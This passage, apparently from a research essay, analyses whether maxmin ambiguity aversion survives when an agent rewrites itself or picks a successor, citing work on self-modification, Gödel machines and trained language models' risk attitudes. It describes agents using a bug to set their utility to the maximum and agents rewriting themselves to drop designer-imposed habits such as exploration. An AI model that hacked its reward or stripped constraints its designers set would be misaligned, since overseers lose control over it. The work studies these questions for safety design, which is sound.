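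They also observe that choices depend on context, as the policy-level agent's did in the fair-coin game. A trader who keeps to such plans buys at 45 cents if the price was uncertain at the planning stage, but not if 45 cents was the only possible price. The results about matching priors apply to each of these problems separately, so they don't show whether one prior can serve in several, which matters to an agent choosing a successor.

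### Three successors, two ways of selecting the bet

Suppose the agent expects one of two situations. In one, a fair coin selects bet 1 or bet 2, as before. In the other, some process selects the bet, and the agent has no idea how likely each bet is. In both situations, the agent sees the offer before it answers, and whoever makes the offer knows no more about the mystery coin than the agent does.

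An expected-utility maximizer with a prior of 0.5 accepts every bet it is offered. This is worth 5 cents when the fair coin selects the bet. When the unknown process selects it, the agent has an expected loss of 6 cents in the worst case, where the process always offers bet 1 and the coin leans toward tails, or always offers bet 2 and the coin leans toward heads. The choice-by-choice agent refuses every bet and gets 0 in both situations. The policy-level agent accepts when the fair coin selects the bet but refuses when the unknown process does, because then no known toss balances one bet against the other.

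| Lowest expected value in cents | Fair coin selects | Unknown process selects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer, heads at 0.5 | +5 | −6 |
| Choice-by-choice maxmin | 0 | 0 |
| Policy-level maxmin | +5 | 0 |

By the original agent's standard, policy-level maxmin is the best of these successors. It does as well as the best of the others in each situation. If the agent knows that the fair coin will select with probability q, policy-level maxmin is worth 5q cents, more than either of the others for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

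This looks like a win for the view that ambiguity aversion survives. The successor refuses single bets for no reason except that the odds are unknown, and the obvious expected-utility maximizer does worse. But an expected-utility maximizer doesn't have to use the obvious prior. Consider one that believes the following:

- The mystery coin is equally likely to have a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of heads.
- If a fair coin selects the bet, the selection has nothing to do with the mystery coin.
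- If the unknown process selects the bet, it offers bet 1 when the chance of heads is 0.4 and bet 2 when it is 0.6.

When the fair coin selects the bet, this agent learns nothing from the offer, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5, values either bet at 5 cents and accepts. When the unknown process offers bet 1, the agent concludes that heads has a probability of only 0.4, so the bet is worth −6 cents and it refuses. It likewise refuses bet 2 from that process, because it concludes that tails has a probability of only 0.4. It makes the same choices as the policy-level agent in both situations, using one prior and Bayes' rule.

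The same prior also shows that the policy-level agent has found the best guarantee. No plan is worth more than 5q cents under this prior, so no plan can be worth more than that under every prior.

The matching prior is an odd belief, however. It assumes that the choice of bet tracks the mystery coin perfectly, yet by assumption whoever selects the bet knows nothing about the coin. The correlation comes from averaging two admissible priors, one with a 0.4 coin and a process that always offers bet 1, and another with a 0.6 coin and a process that always offers bet 2. The process doesn't respond to the coin in either prior, but the bet and the coin are perfectly correlated in their average. Adding this average to the set changes no worst case, but an agent that adopts it as its only belief will act as though the bookmaker were cheating.

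An expected-utility maximizer that treats the coin and the unknown process as independent can match the policy-level agent only with a degenerate prior. If both bets have positive probability, refusing both would require the chance of heads to be at most 5/11 and at least 6/11, which is impossible. A prior on which the process always offers bet 1 avoids this contradiction, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do if offered bet 2.

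A prior that matches a worst-case policy can sound reasonable. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a trader who thinks that prices might be related to final values in any way. If this trader follows maxmin, he can refuse to trade at any price. An expected-utility maximizer can also refuse if he believes that the asset's expected value always equals its price, a belief that many economists hold about markets.

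### A new prior for each problem

The matching prior depends on what the agent is betting on as well as on what it knows. Suppose the unknown process lights either a red or a green lamp, and the bookmaker offers bet 1 if the lamp is red and bet 2 if it is green. The prior just described then links a red lamp with a coin that leans toward tails.

Now the bookmaker swaps the bets, so that red means bet 2 and green means bet 1. The agent has learned nothing new about the coin or the lamps. The policy-level agent still refuses both bets. But after a red lamp, an expected-utility maximizer with the old prior gives tails a 0.6 chance, values bet 2 at 16 cents and accepts it. After a green lamp, it accepts bet 1 for the same reason. The original agent thinks each of these bets could be worth −6 cents. To keep matching the policy-level agent, the expected-utility maximizer would have to believe that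 red is now a sign of heads, and its only reason would be that the payoffs had changed.

A prior can cover both versions of the game by linking red with tails in one and with heads in the other. More generally, if the agent can list every situation it might meet, it can treat the list as one large problem, to which the minimax theorem applies. But the large problem may have a different answer from the smaller ones. For example, if a fair toss decides which lamp goes with which bet, each bet is equally likely whatever the lamps do. The policy-level agent then accepts both bets, just as it does when the fair coin selects the bet directly.

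The agent would also have to find the prior. Except in easy cases or by a lucky guess, that means solving the maxmin problem over the original set of priors, which is the calculation that conversion was supposed to replace. The prior then records the result, much as the plan itself would. Its one practical advantage is that the successor can update by Bayes' rule, without the offsets of the infra-Bayesian update.

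Ties cause a further difficulty. The minimax theorem shows that the best worst-case plan is *a* best plan under the least favourable prior, and there may be others. In Raiffa's example, that prior has equal numbers of green and yellow balls. Green, yellow and the coin toss then all win half the time, so an expected-utility maximizer might as well bet on green. If the urn turns out to hold no green balls, it has no chance at all. It could have followed the maxmin plan, but nothing in its preferences made it do so. (The prior that links the unknown process to the mystery coin has no such ties, since accepting is worth either 5 cents or −6.)

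The matching prior need not represent what the agent believes. In a co-written online post, Jesse Clifton argues that a prior that rationalizes an agent's decisions after the fact may have nothing to do with the beliefs the agent endorses. An agent can use imprecise probabilities and a rule for choosing among plans, and still avoid dominated strategies, without consulting such a prior.

Both sides of the 2014 argument can therefore be right. For every problem whose options, payoffs and possible observations the agent can set out in advance, some prior in its convex set makes the best worst-case policy optimal. In this sense, the participant who said that a maxmin agent choosing a policy becomes Bayesian was right, provided that the agent can randomize where it needs to. But that prior depends on the problem. No single prior works for every problem the agent could face, whereas the set of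 priors together with the maxmin rule does, so the participant who expected ambiguity aversion to survive was right about that. If an agent choosing a successor knows everything the successor will face, it can convert to a matching prior and lose nothing by its own standard, as long as ties are broken in favor of the best worst-case policy. Otherwise, it has reason to pass on the whole set, because a successor that kept only the prior could not work out the right prior for a new problem.

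## How timing and doubts about the rewrite affect the choice

Before the fair coin lands, the maxmin agent would pay up to 5 cents for a successor that accepts whichever bet comes up. Suppose instead that it can first rewrite itself only after the coin has landed heads and the bookmaker has offered bet 1. At that point, a successor that accepts has a worst case of −6 cents and one that refuses is worth 0, so a choice-by-choice agent declines the rewrite even if it is free. Its priors, utility function and rule are the same as before, but it now knows that it will be offered bet 1, without the chance of bet 2 that hedged it.

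### What a late rewrite can still change

If the agent installs the infra-Bayesian update after seeing heads, its successor will still refuse bet 1, as the agent would have, because the update starts from that moment with no offset for bet 2. The agent could add the missing offset by hand, but by its present rule that would mean building a successor that makes a bad bet.

An agent that rewrites itself late can still benefit if more tosses are to come, but it will bind only the choices whose evidence has not yet arrived. Suppose the agent sees the first of 1,000 tosses before it can edit its code. A successor that refuses the present bet and accepts the other 999 is worth $49.95 in the worst case, and one that accepts all 1,000 is worth $49.89. The agent would install either rather than stay as it is, but it prefers the one that refuses the present bet.

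The value of a rewrite falls gradually as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent gets a hint about the toss and gives heads a probability h of at least one half. Its best rewrite accepts bet 2 whenever the bookmaker offers it, but accepts bet 1 only with probability (1 − h)/h. The agent is then equally likely to end up with either bet, so the mystery coin's bias cancels out and the plan is worth 10(1 − h) cents under every prior. That is 5 cents without a hint, 2 cents if heads is 80 percent likely, and nothing once the agent is certain of heads.

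Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, found a similar pattern in agents that face no ambiguity. Their agent follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. It knows that someone will copy it and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player whose choice cannot affect the other's always does better by defecting. Before being copied, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Afterward, it sees no point in doing so.

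Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such an agent's successor would do well in problems of this kind if they begin after the rewrite, but badly if they began before it. In one of their cases, a researcher obtains the agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent would pay $100 million to stop a computer virus. The researcher releases the virus only if the agent would pay. The agent could modify itself to refuse before the researcher decides, but it assumes it cannot affect the prediction and remains willing to pay.

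They consider this a mistake, because the agent and the version that the researcher studies run the same code and would make the same choice. The late maxmin agent is harder to fault, since nothing it does will bring back bet 2, but its designers may still wish it had accepted. An agent that first runs after the toss has no earlier moment when it would choose to accept, so designers who want it to accept must build that into the first version.

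### Agents that judge rewrites by their present goals

The agent rejects the late rewrite because it judges the successor by the rule it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when agents use other standards. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The paper defines three types of agent.

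| Type of agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow later | Response to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Present or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose the agent plays chess for reward and discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, because it will then rate every outcome as perfect. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as before, so it has no reason to use the bug or avoid it, and may use it by accident. The realistic agent avoids the bug, because its successor would no longer try to win.

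Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had shown earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that break ties in any way.

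The maxmin agent is realistic in this sense, since it predicts what its successor will do and judges the results by its present utility function. Yet before the toss it wants to replace its policy. The proof does not apply because it assumes a single probability distribution. With one distribution, the value of a plan is an average of the values of its continuations, so a plan that is best at the start is still best after each observation. Worst cases don't combine in this way. For the plan of accepting either bet, taking the worst case after each result of the toss and then averaging gives

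½ × (−6) + ½ × (−6) = −6 cents,

whereas averaging first and then taking the worst case gives +5.

An agent that always used the first calculation would refuse the two bets both before and after the toss, and would see no gain in a rewrite. Engineers use this stage-by-stage method to plan under unknown probabilities, but it is valid only for some sets of priors. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that for sets in general, there may be no policy that is best from every starting point. In the fair-coin game, no policy is best both before and after the toss. The method works if the set is rectangular, which roughly means that the unknown probabilities in one situation do not restrict those in another. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions work in decision theory that connects rectangular sets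 of priors with dynamic consistency.

The agent's set in the fair-coin game is not rectangular, because the same mystery coin settles both bets. If the bookmaker used a different mystery coin for each bet, both coins could be biased against the agent. Accepting either bet would then have a worst case of −6 cents even before the toss, so the agent would not change its mind after the toss. The agent gains from a rewrite only if it expects choices in which one unknown quantity links different branches, as the mystery coin's bias does.

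Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent may remove habits its designer imposed. A learning system should sometimes try unfamiliar actions, but this exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. A cautious habit added to an expected-utility maximizer would be just as vulnerable. Ambiguity aversion is more likely to survive if it is part of the standard the agent uses to judge rewrites.

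### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a stricter procedure. A Gödel machine starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. The machine may rewrite its code, including the proof searcher, but only after the searcher finds a rewrite and a proof that making it now would yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so a rewrite that passes this test is also better than waiting for another.

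Schmidhuber's main formula uses expected utility, but he mentions worst-case performance as an alternative. Before the toss, a maxmin Gödel machine could easily prove that it should switch to accepting either bet, since 5 is more than 0. After heads, it could not prove that it should accept bet 1, because that is false by its own criterion.

With a worst-case criterion, "improvement" can mean either a better worst case or a better result under every prior. Suppose the machine's present policy is to accept only bet 2. Accepting either bet raises the worst case from −3 to +5 cents, so the maxmin rule recommends the change. But if the mystery coin's chance of heads is 0.4, the change costs the machine 3 cents. A machine that required an improvement under every prior would therefore keep its present policy, only because it already had it.

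The choice can also depend on how the machine handles ties. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version that makes a rewrite once it has proved that the result will be no worse. Under that version, a policy-level maxmin machine that expected only the fair-coin game could become an expected-utility maximizer with a prior of 0.5, since both are worth 5 cents. Under the strict version, it would stay as it was.

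Either version must ignore improvements it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for automatic checks, which is that no check that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, they construct a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. An agent can stay safe by rejecting whatever it cannot verify, but it will then miss some improvements. But the result is about checks that must handle every possible program, so a successor that differs from the agent only in accepting bets picked by a fair coin might still be simple enough to verify.

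### When the rewrite might fail

Even if the agent can prove that the successor's plan is better, it may make a mistake in building the successor. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a rewrite will gain the agent $50 over 1,000 rounds of the fair-coin game, but will lose it $1,000 if something goes wrong. The agent knows only that the probability of failure is no higher than q. In dollars, the worst-case value of the rewrite is

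50(1 − q) − 1,000q = 50 − 1,050q,

which is positive only if q is below 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent. If the agent cannot rule out a higher probability, it stays as it is.

If the failure rate of the same rewrite could be anywhere from 0 to 8 percent, an expected-utility maximizer would use a single estimate. With an estimate of 4 percent, it values the rewrite at $8 and accepts it. The maxmin agent uses 8 percent, values the rewrite at −$34 and declines. Its ambiguity aversion about the rewrite therefore keeps it from removing its ambiguity aversion about the coin. But this result depends on the agent's confidence in its present code. If the old code might also fail, with an unknown probability of up to 2 percent and the same loss, keeping it is worth −$20 in the worst case. The worst-case failure rate below which the agent accepts the rewrite then rises to 70/1,050, or about 6.7 percent.

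The agent may also be able to commit itself without changing its code, by declining to look at the toss before answering, as in the consistent planning that Siniscalchi describes. If the bookmaker charges 1 cent a round for not looking, the agent makes $40 over 1,000 rounds. The rewrite would then earn only $10 more, so the highest acceptable failure rate falls to 10/1,050, or just under 1 percent. If not looking is free, the rewrite earns nothing extra and isn't worth any risk of failure.

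These figures also depend on the agent knowing how often it will play. If it knows only that the number of rounds is between 0 and 1,000, then in the worst case it never plays and gains nothing from the rewrite, so it will not pay for the rewrite or accept any risk of failure.

The agent can try to lower q by testing the successor. Suppose it rules out any failure rate that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing the unbroken run of successes it has seen. It then needs 62 successful tests to bring q below 4.8 percent. It needs some cutoff like this because if it treated each possible failure rate as a separate prior and never discarded any, no number of successes would reassure it.

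However, the agent gives up 5 cents for every round it spends testing. If all the tests succeed, the worst-case value of the rewrite peaks at about $25 after roughly 250 tests. Rewriting earlier applies the change to more of the agent's choices, but waiting lets the agent learn more about the successor.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests on fresh data. They divide a fixed total error probability δ among the tests, for example by allowing the kth test δ/[k(k + 1)]. The chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement is then at most δ. In one of their simulations, a system that screened each proposal on only eight pairs of results accepted at least one such update in 76.5 percent of runs.

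Stricter tests need much more data. With δ at 5 percent, the formula for Wu and colleagues' simplest test requires about 2,900 rounds to guarantee an 80 percent chance of confirming a gain of 5 cents a round. That is nearly three times as many rounds as the agent will play, so it does better to calculate the gain and test only whether the new code works as intended. Their guarantee also requires that updates cannot change the testing system, so it does not cover an agent that rewrites all of itself.

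Even reliable tests may measure the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score on a limited test rises at every step while true performance falls.

An agent's errors of judgement can also build up over many rewrites. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the reassuring theorem of Everitt and colleagues fails for agents that optimize imperfectly. An agent that discounts the future and accepts any option close enough to the best may choose a rewrite that ruins it much later, because the distant loss looks negligible now. If it discounts by 1 percent per step and tolerates errors of one ten-thousandth of the most it could ever gain, the paper's formula implies that after about 900 steps it could lose everything still attainable. Errors in its beliefs or its utility function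 do not grow in this way. The formula gives a worst case rather than a forecast, but a maxmin agent judges its options by the worst case. If it doubted its own judgement, it might prefer to make one rewrite and then give up the ability to make more.

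## What experiments on trained models show

The agent in these arguments uses one rule both to make choices and to judge proposed changes to itself. A language model may have no such rule. Its designers train it instead of programming its choices, so researchers have to infer from its answers whether it has a settled attitude to unknown odds. Only a model with such an attitude could use it to choose a successor.

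### Known and unknown urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on a version of Ellsberg's problem: Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. In a typical prompt, one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, the other holds 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and the model wins $30 if it draws red from the urn it picks. The researchers varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options. Most of the models picked the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

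The smaller Qwen3 model behaved quite differently when it knew the odds. If it wrote out its reasoning first, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. A maxmin agent that values each dollar equally would also be indifferent to risk but dislike unknown odds.

But the urn test cannot establish that the model is such an agent. In the sample prompt, only red pays. Ellsberg's contradiction also requires a bet on black, because someone who merely thinks the unknown urn has few red balls will prefer the known urn for red. The prompt also doesn't test how much the model would give up for the known urn. An expected-utility maximizer that gives red an even chance in both urns faces a tie, and it can break the tie the same way every time without losing expected utility. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump does not apply to such an agent.

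The researchers could measure the strength of the preference by changing the prompt to replace red balls in the known urn with black ones, one at a time. With 24 red balls, the known bet is worth $14.40 instead of $15, so an agent that chose the known urn only to break a tie would switch to the unknown urn. An agent that puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case, in which the unknown urn has no red balls, values that urn at 0.45 × $30 = $13.50. It would stay with the known urn at 23 red balls and switch at 22. A pure maxmin agent that considers every ratio possible would stay as long as the known urn had any red balls.

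Dembo and colleagues gave people a task that also measures the strength of the preference. Subjects could hold equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds, which removes the ambiguity, or hold more of one, so each allocation shows how much ambiguity the person is willing to bear.

The preference for the known urn was also easy to shift. Earlier research found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity, and Tak and colleagues induced something like sadness in the models in two ways. When they prompted the smaller Qwen3 model to play a sad person, it chose the known urn slightly more often. When they instead added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations, it chose the known urn less often, especially at high stakes. The larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically. An agent this sensitive might approve a successor under one prompt and reject it under another.

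Tak and colleagues also report that models obey the axioms of expected-utility theory more often when they reason before answering. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the models' preference for the known urn. The tests of the independence axiom used known probabilities and told the model to maximize its money, and a maxmin agent given the same instruction could pass them.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave Ellsberg-style urns and insurance claims to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wanted to measure how closely their choices follow expected utility. In his model, the probability of choosing option i is

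P(i) = exp(α · EU(i)) / Σ exp(α · EU(j)),

where EU is expected utility under a single probability distribution and the sum runs over all the options j. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always picks the best option. Helzner varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, and detected an effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

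Helzner says that his method does not test for ambiguity aversion, and the mystery coin is an example of why. Suppose we treat cents as utility, and an agent always refuses bet 1 and bet 2 when each is offered alone. The two bets' expected values always add up to 10 cents, so any α above zero makes the pair of refusals less likely than random choice does, and the best fit is α = 0. A maxmin agent that follows its rule perfectly would therefore get the same score as an agent that chooses at random.

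Helzner also found that realistic amounts of data on choices under uncertainty provide little information about an agent's beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. A study of ambiguity aversion in models would have the same problem, which is another reason to include bets on both colours and bets at known odds.

### Copied answers and calculated ones

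A model might also choose the known urn because people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human preferences. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models which one people preferred. Across 100 separate sessions per model in each condition, the models favoured safe payments in that currency, though less strongly when this cost them more.

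In a second study, the prompt described human choices that gave no evidence that people favored one currency over the other. For example, it reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two currencies equally would. The models still showed a bias toward the currency that people had chosen.

The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from texts that called it a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed them reviews of the research that estimated the weight on losses at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times the weight on gains. Models shown a higher estimate were more loss averse in their own choices. They had told the models to answer using only the text provided, which makes this result less surprising. Because the reviews were in the prompt, the experiment also does not directly show what models learn from similar texts in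 training.

Still, Ellsberg's problem is famous, so a model has probably seen many descriptions of how people answer it. If it always gave the most common human answer, it would turn a majority preference into a nearly unanimous one, much as Tak and colleagues found. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model's answers about urns are weak evidence of how it would evaluate a successor, because it has far fewer human answers to copy on that question.

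Some evidence suggests that models' answers to such tasks became more like people's as the models grew. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period six questions about preferences, including one of Ellsberg's. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. The researchers suspect that training on people's ratings of answers is partly responsible. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers modestly less human. Because the totals combine six different questions, they don't establish a trend in ambiguity aversion.

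More recent models seem to calculate more. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They asked about each amount 50 times and estimated the sure payment that a model found as good as the gamble. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count the last figure as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. (The likely reason is that a model that breaks the tie at 10 in favour of the sure payment switches somewhere between 9 and 10.)

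The newer models' answers also depended less on wording and layout, except that the estimate for Claude Opus 5 changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change in that test. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, and Opus 5 has the highest. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they more often maximize expected value.

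Every gamble in the study had known, even odds. At those odds, a maxmin agent that values each token equally gives the same answers as an expected-utility maximizer, so the results don't show that training is already turning models into expected-utility maximizers. The small Qwen3 model followed expected value at known odds but still avoided the urn with unknown odds, so a model can look like an expected-utility maximizer in one kind of test and not in the other.

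### Training an attitude to risk

Ambiguity aversion can guide how an agent rewrites itself only if it carries over to choices unlike those in training. Two studies test whether a trained attitude carries over in this way, but both concern risk rather than ambiguity, because their main tests use gambles whose probabilities are all given.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on astronomically large ones. The target was an agent with the utility function

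u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is in dollars. This agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Its utility can never rise above 0, so beyond a certain point larger prizes hardly matter to it. A sure $100 gives it a utility of −0.37. A gamble that pays an immense fortune with probability q, and otherwise nothing, has a utility of about −(1 − q). The agent prefers the gamble only if q is above about 63 percent, however large the fortune.

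A model that had learned this rule would therefore handle astronomical prizes too, but one that had only memorized which small bets to avoid might not. The untrained model chose the suitably cautious option in about 2 percent of the astronomical cases. The table shows the results after the researchers trained or steered it at low stakes.

| Method | Cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
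| None | 2% |
| Training on worked answers | 70% |
| Training on worked answers, including exact ties | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering the model's internal activations | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in four other models. So training taught the models something more general than a list of small bets, but even the best methods failed in about three in ten cases.

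Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to score answers instead of writing them. It ranked suitably cautious reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 percent of pairs. Choosing a successor might be more like scoring than acting, since the agent has to recognize good choices in another system. If so, a model could be better at picking a successor with a certain attitude than at acting on that attitude itself. This is speculative because the scoring model was trained specifically to recognize the attitude.

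Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the same attitude by describing a character. They wrote short first-person texts about an agent with steeply diminishing marginal utility for money and other resources. One copy of a model, the teacher, had such a text in its prompt. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the text, and training made its answers more like those the teacher would have given. None of the training questions offered a choice between two options with numerical probabilities, the format of Zhang and colleagues' test.

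The researchers used two Qwen and two Gemma models. On the standard test, the Gemma students did nearly as well as their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The researchers then changed the format, for example by making the model act through a software tool or by removing the menu of options. Across four such tests, the best students on the two Qwen models made the target choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the standard format. But on the Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well as the students or better.

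One of the changed tests replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". These words do not specify a single probability, so they bring the task closer to ambiguity. But the test measured only whether the model still avoided large risks. Detecting ambiguity aversion would require comparing a bet described in words with one at a stated probability, and then doing the same for the opposite bet.

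Character training also had side effects. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and all four models came to favour immediate rewards more strongly. The stronger preference for immediate rewards could matter for self-modification, because a rewrite usually takes effort now and brings benefits over many later choices. An agent that cared less about later rewards would have less reason to change its rule, whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

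Dhoot and colleagues describe the target utility function as "(plausibly) reflectively stable", citing the philosophers who proposed it. Their experiments show that an attitude learned in training can generalize to new questions. They did not test reflective stability, because the models never had a chance to keep or discard the attitude.

### A programmed worst-case agent

Aryal and colleagues wrote the worst-case rule into the code of their infra-Bayesian agent, so it has no such gap between its rule and its behaviour. Its results therefore show how the rule performs, but not whether training would produce it.

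In the most informative experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. One arm pays 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only possible payoffs. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also sometimes costs the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepares for the worse case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that start with a specific probability of being in a risky world and choose the arm with the higher expected payoff.

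| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in. The worst-case rule does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. It also loses a good deal of reward in mostly safe worlds. The tie in the first two rows fits the earlier result that some single prior can often reproduce the best worst-case policy in a given problem.

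In another of their experiments, the agent knows only that one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities every round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and does not switch even if the first arm keeps paying more. The rule requires this because past results carry no information about the next round. A Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the possible probabilities would also choose the second arm.

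Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step planning for later work, so their agent has not faced anything like the fair-coin game. The agent also cannot edit its rule. The rule implies that it would reject a successor that expected only 1 percent of worlds to be risky, because that successor does much worse in a risky world, but the experiment did not observe this.

### Letting a model choose its successor

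AI systems already help make other AI systems, but in these studies people direct the work. In character training, a frozen copy of a model teaches the version that replaces it. Dhoot and colleagues also used AI tools to write code, generate data and help carry out the research, but they decided what attitude the teacher should pass on and reviewed the AI-assisted code. The teacher could not choose a different character for its student or stop the training.

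None of the studies described here lets a model choose its successor, its training data or its decision rule. An experiment with the mystery coin could offer such a choice. Researchers would first train a model to refuse bet 1 and bet 2 when each is offered alone but accept them when offered together, using many coins with different ranges of bias. They would exclude from the training any game in which a fair coin picks the bet, and any choice about successors. They would then check that the model accepts favourable bets on a coin it knows to be fair, because if it refuses them, it may have learned to avoid risk rather than ambiguity.

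Next, they would offer to replace the model with a successor that accepts every bet. The model's answers should depend on the rule it has learned, as the table shows.

| Rule the model has learned | Before the fair toss, for 3 cents | After heads, free | Expecting only bet 1, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-by-choice maxmin | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Policy-level maxmin | Declines | Indifferent | Declines |
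| Expected utility, heads at 0.5 | Declines | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Expected utility, losses count 1.5 times | Declines | Declines | Declines |

Only the choice-by-choice agent has a reason to pay for the replacement before the toss. The replacement is worth 5 cents to it, so it should buy at 3 cents and decline at 7. The policy-level agent and the ordinary expected-utility maximizer would accept either bet anyway, so they gain nothing from the replacement. The agent that dislikes losses would refuse either bet on its own, so it would not choose a successor that accepts.

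The model's choice would have real consequences only if the researchers carried it out and let the successor play for whatever score the model was trained to earn. They could also let the model choose between two sets of training examples, or let it edit a written statement of its rule. If the model declined the successor but picked training examples that produced the same behaviour, its attitude to ambiguity would not be controlling what it chose to become.

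The experiment would need further checks. Invented games with unfamiliar wording would make it harder for the model to copy what people say about Ellsberg's urns. Asking the model to calculate the value of each plan would help distinguish a settled preference from an arithmetic mistake. The researchers should also offer a replacement that makes the same choices and earns an extra cent, because a model that declines even this is probably just refusing to change.

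The same test could show what robust training teaches a model, though the answer may depend on when the training procedure chooses the worst case. If it chooses the worst bias for the mystery coin after the fair toss has determined the bet, each bet loses 6 cents on average, and the model learns to refuse both. If it must fix the bias before the toss, accepting whichever bet the toss selects earns 5 cents on average, and the model learns to accept. Both procedures could count as training for the worst case, but only the first would teach the model a habit that it might later pay to remove.

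## Whether safety proposals can rely on ambiguity aversion to last

Designers who want a cautious AI can build the worst case into its decision rule, or they can give an expected-utility maximizer a utility function that makes large gambles unattractive. The first approach uses ambiguity aversion, so it protects people only while the agent and its successors keep the rule. The second uses risk aversion, and its main proponents chose their version partly because they expect it to last.

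### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that designers cannot list every harm an advanced agent might cause, and so cannot forbid them all. Their idealized agent avoids novelty instead. It gives a probability to each of many world-models, which predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

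- It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover more than a chosen fraction β of the total probability.
- It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
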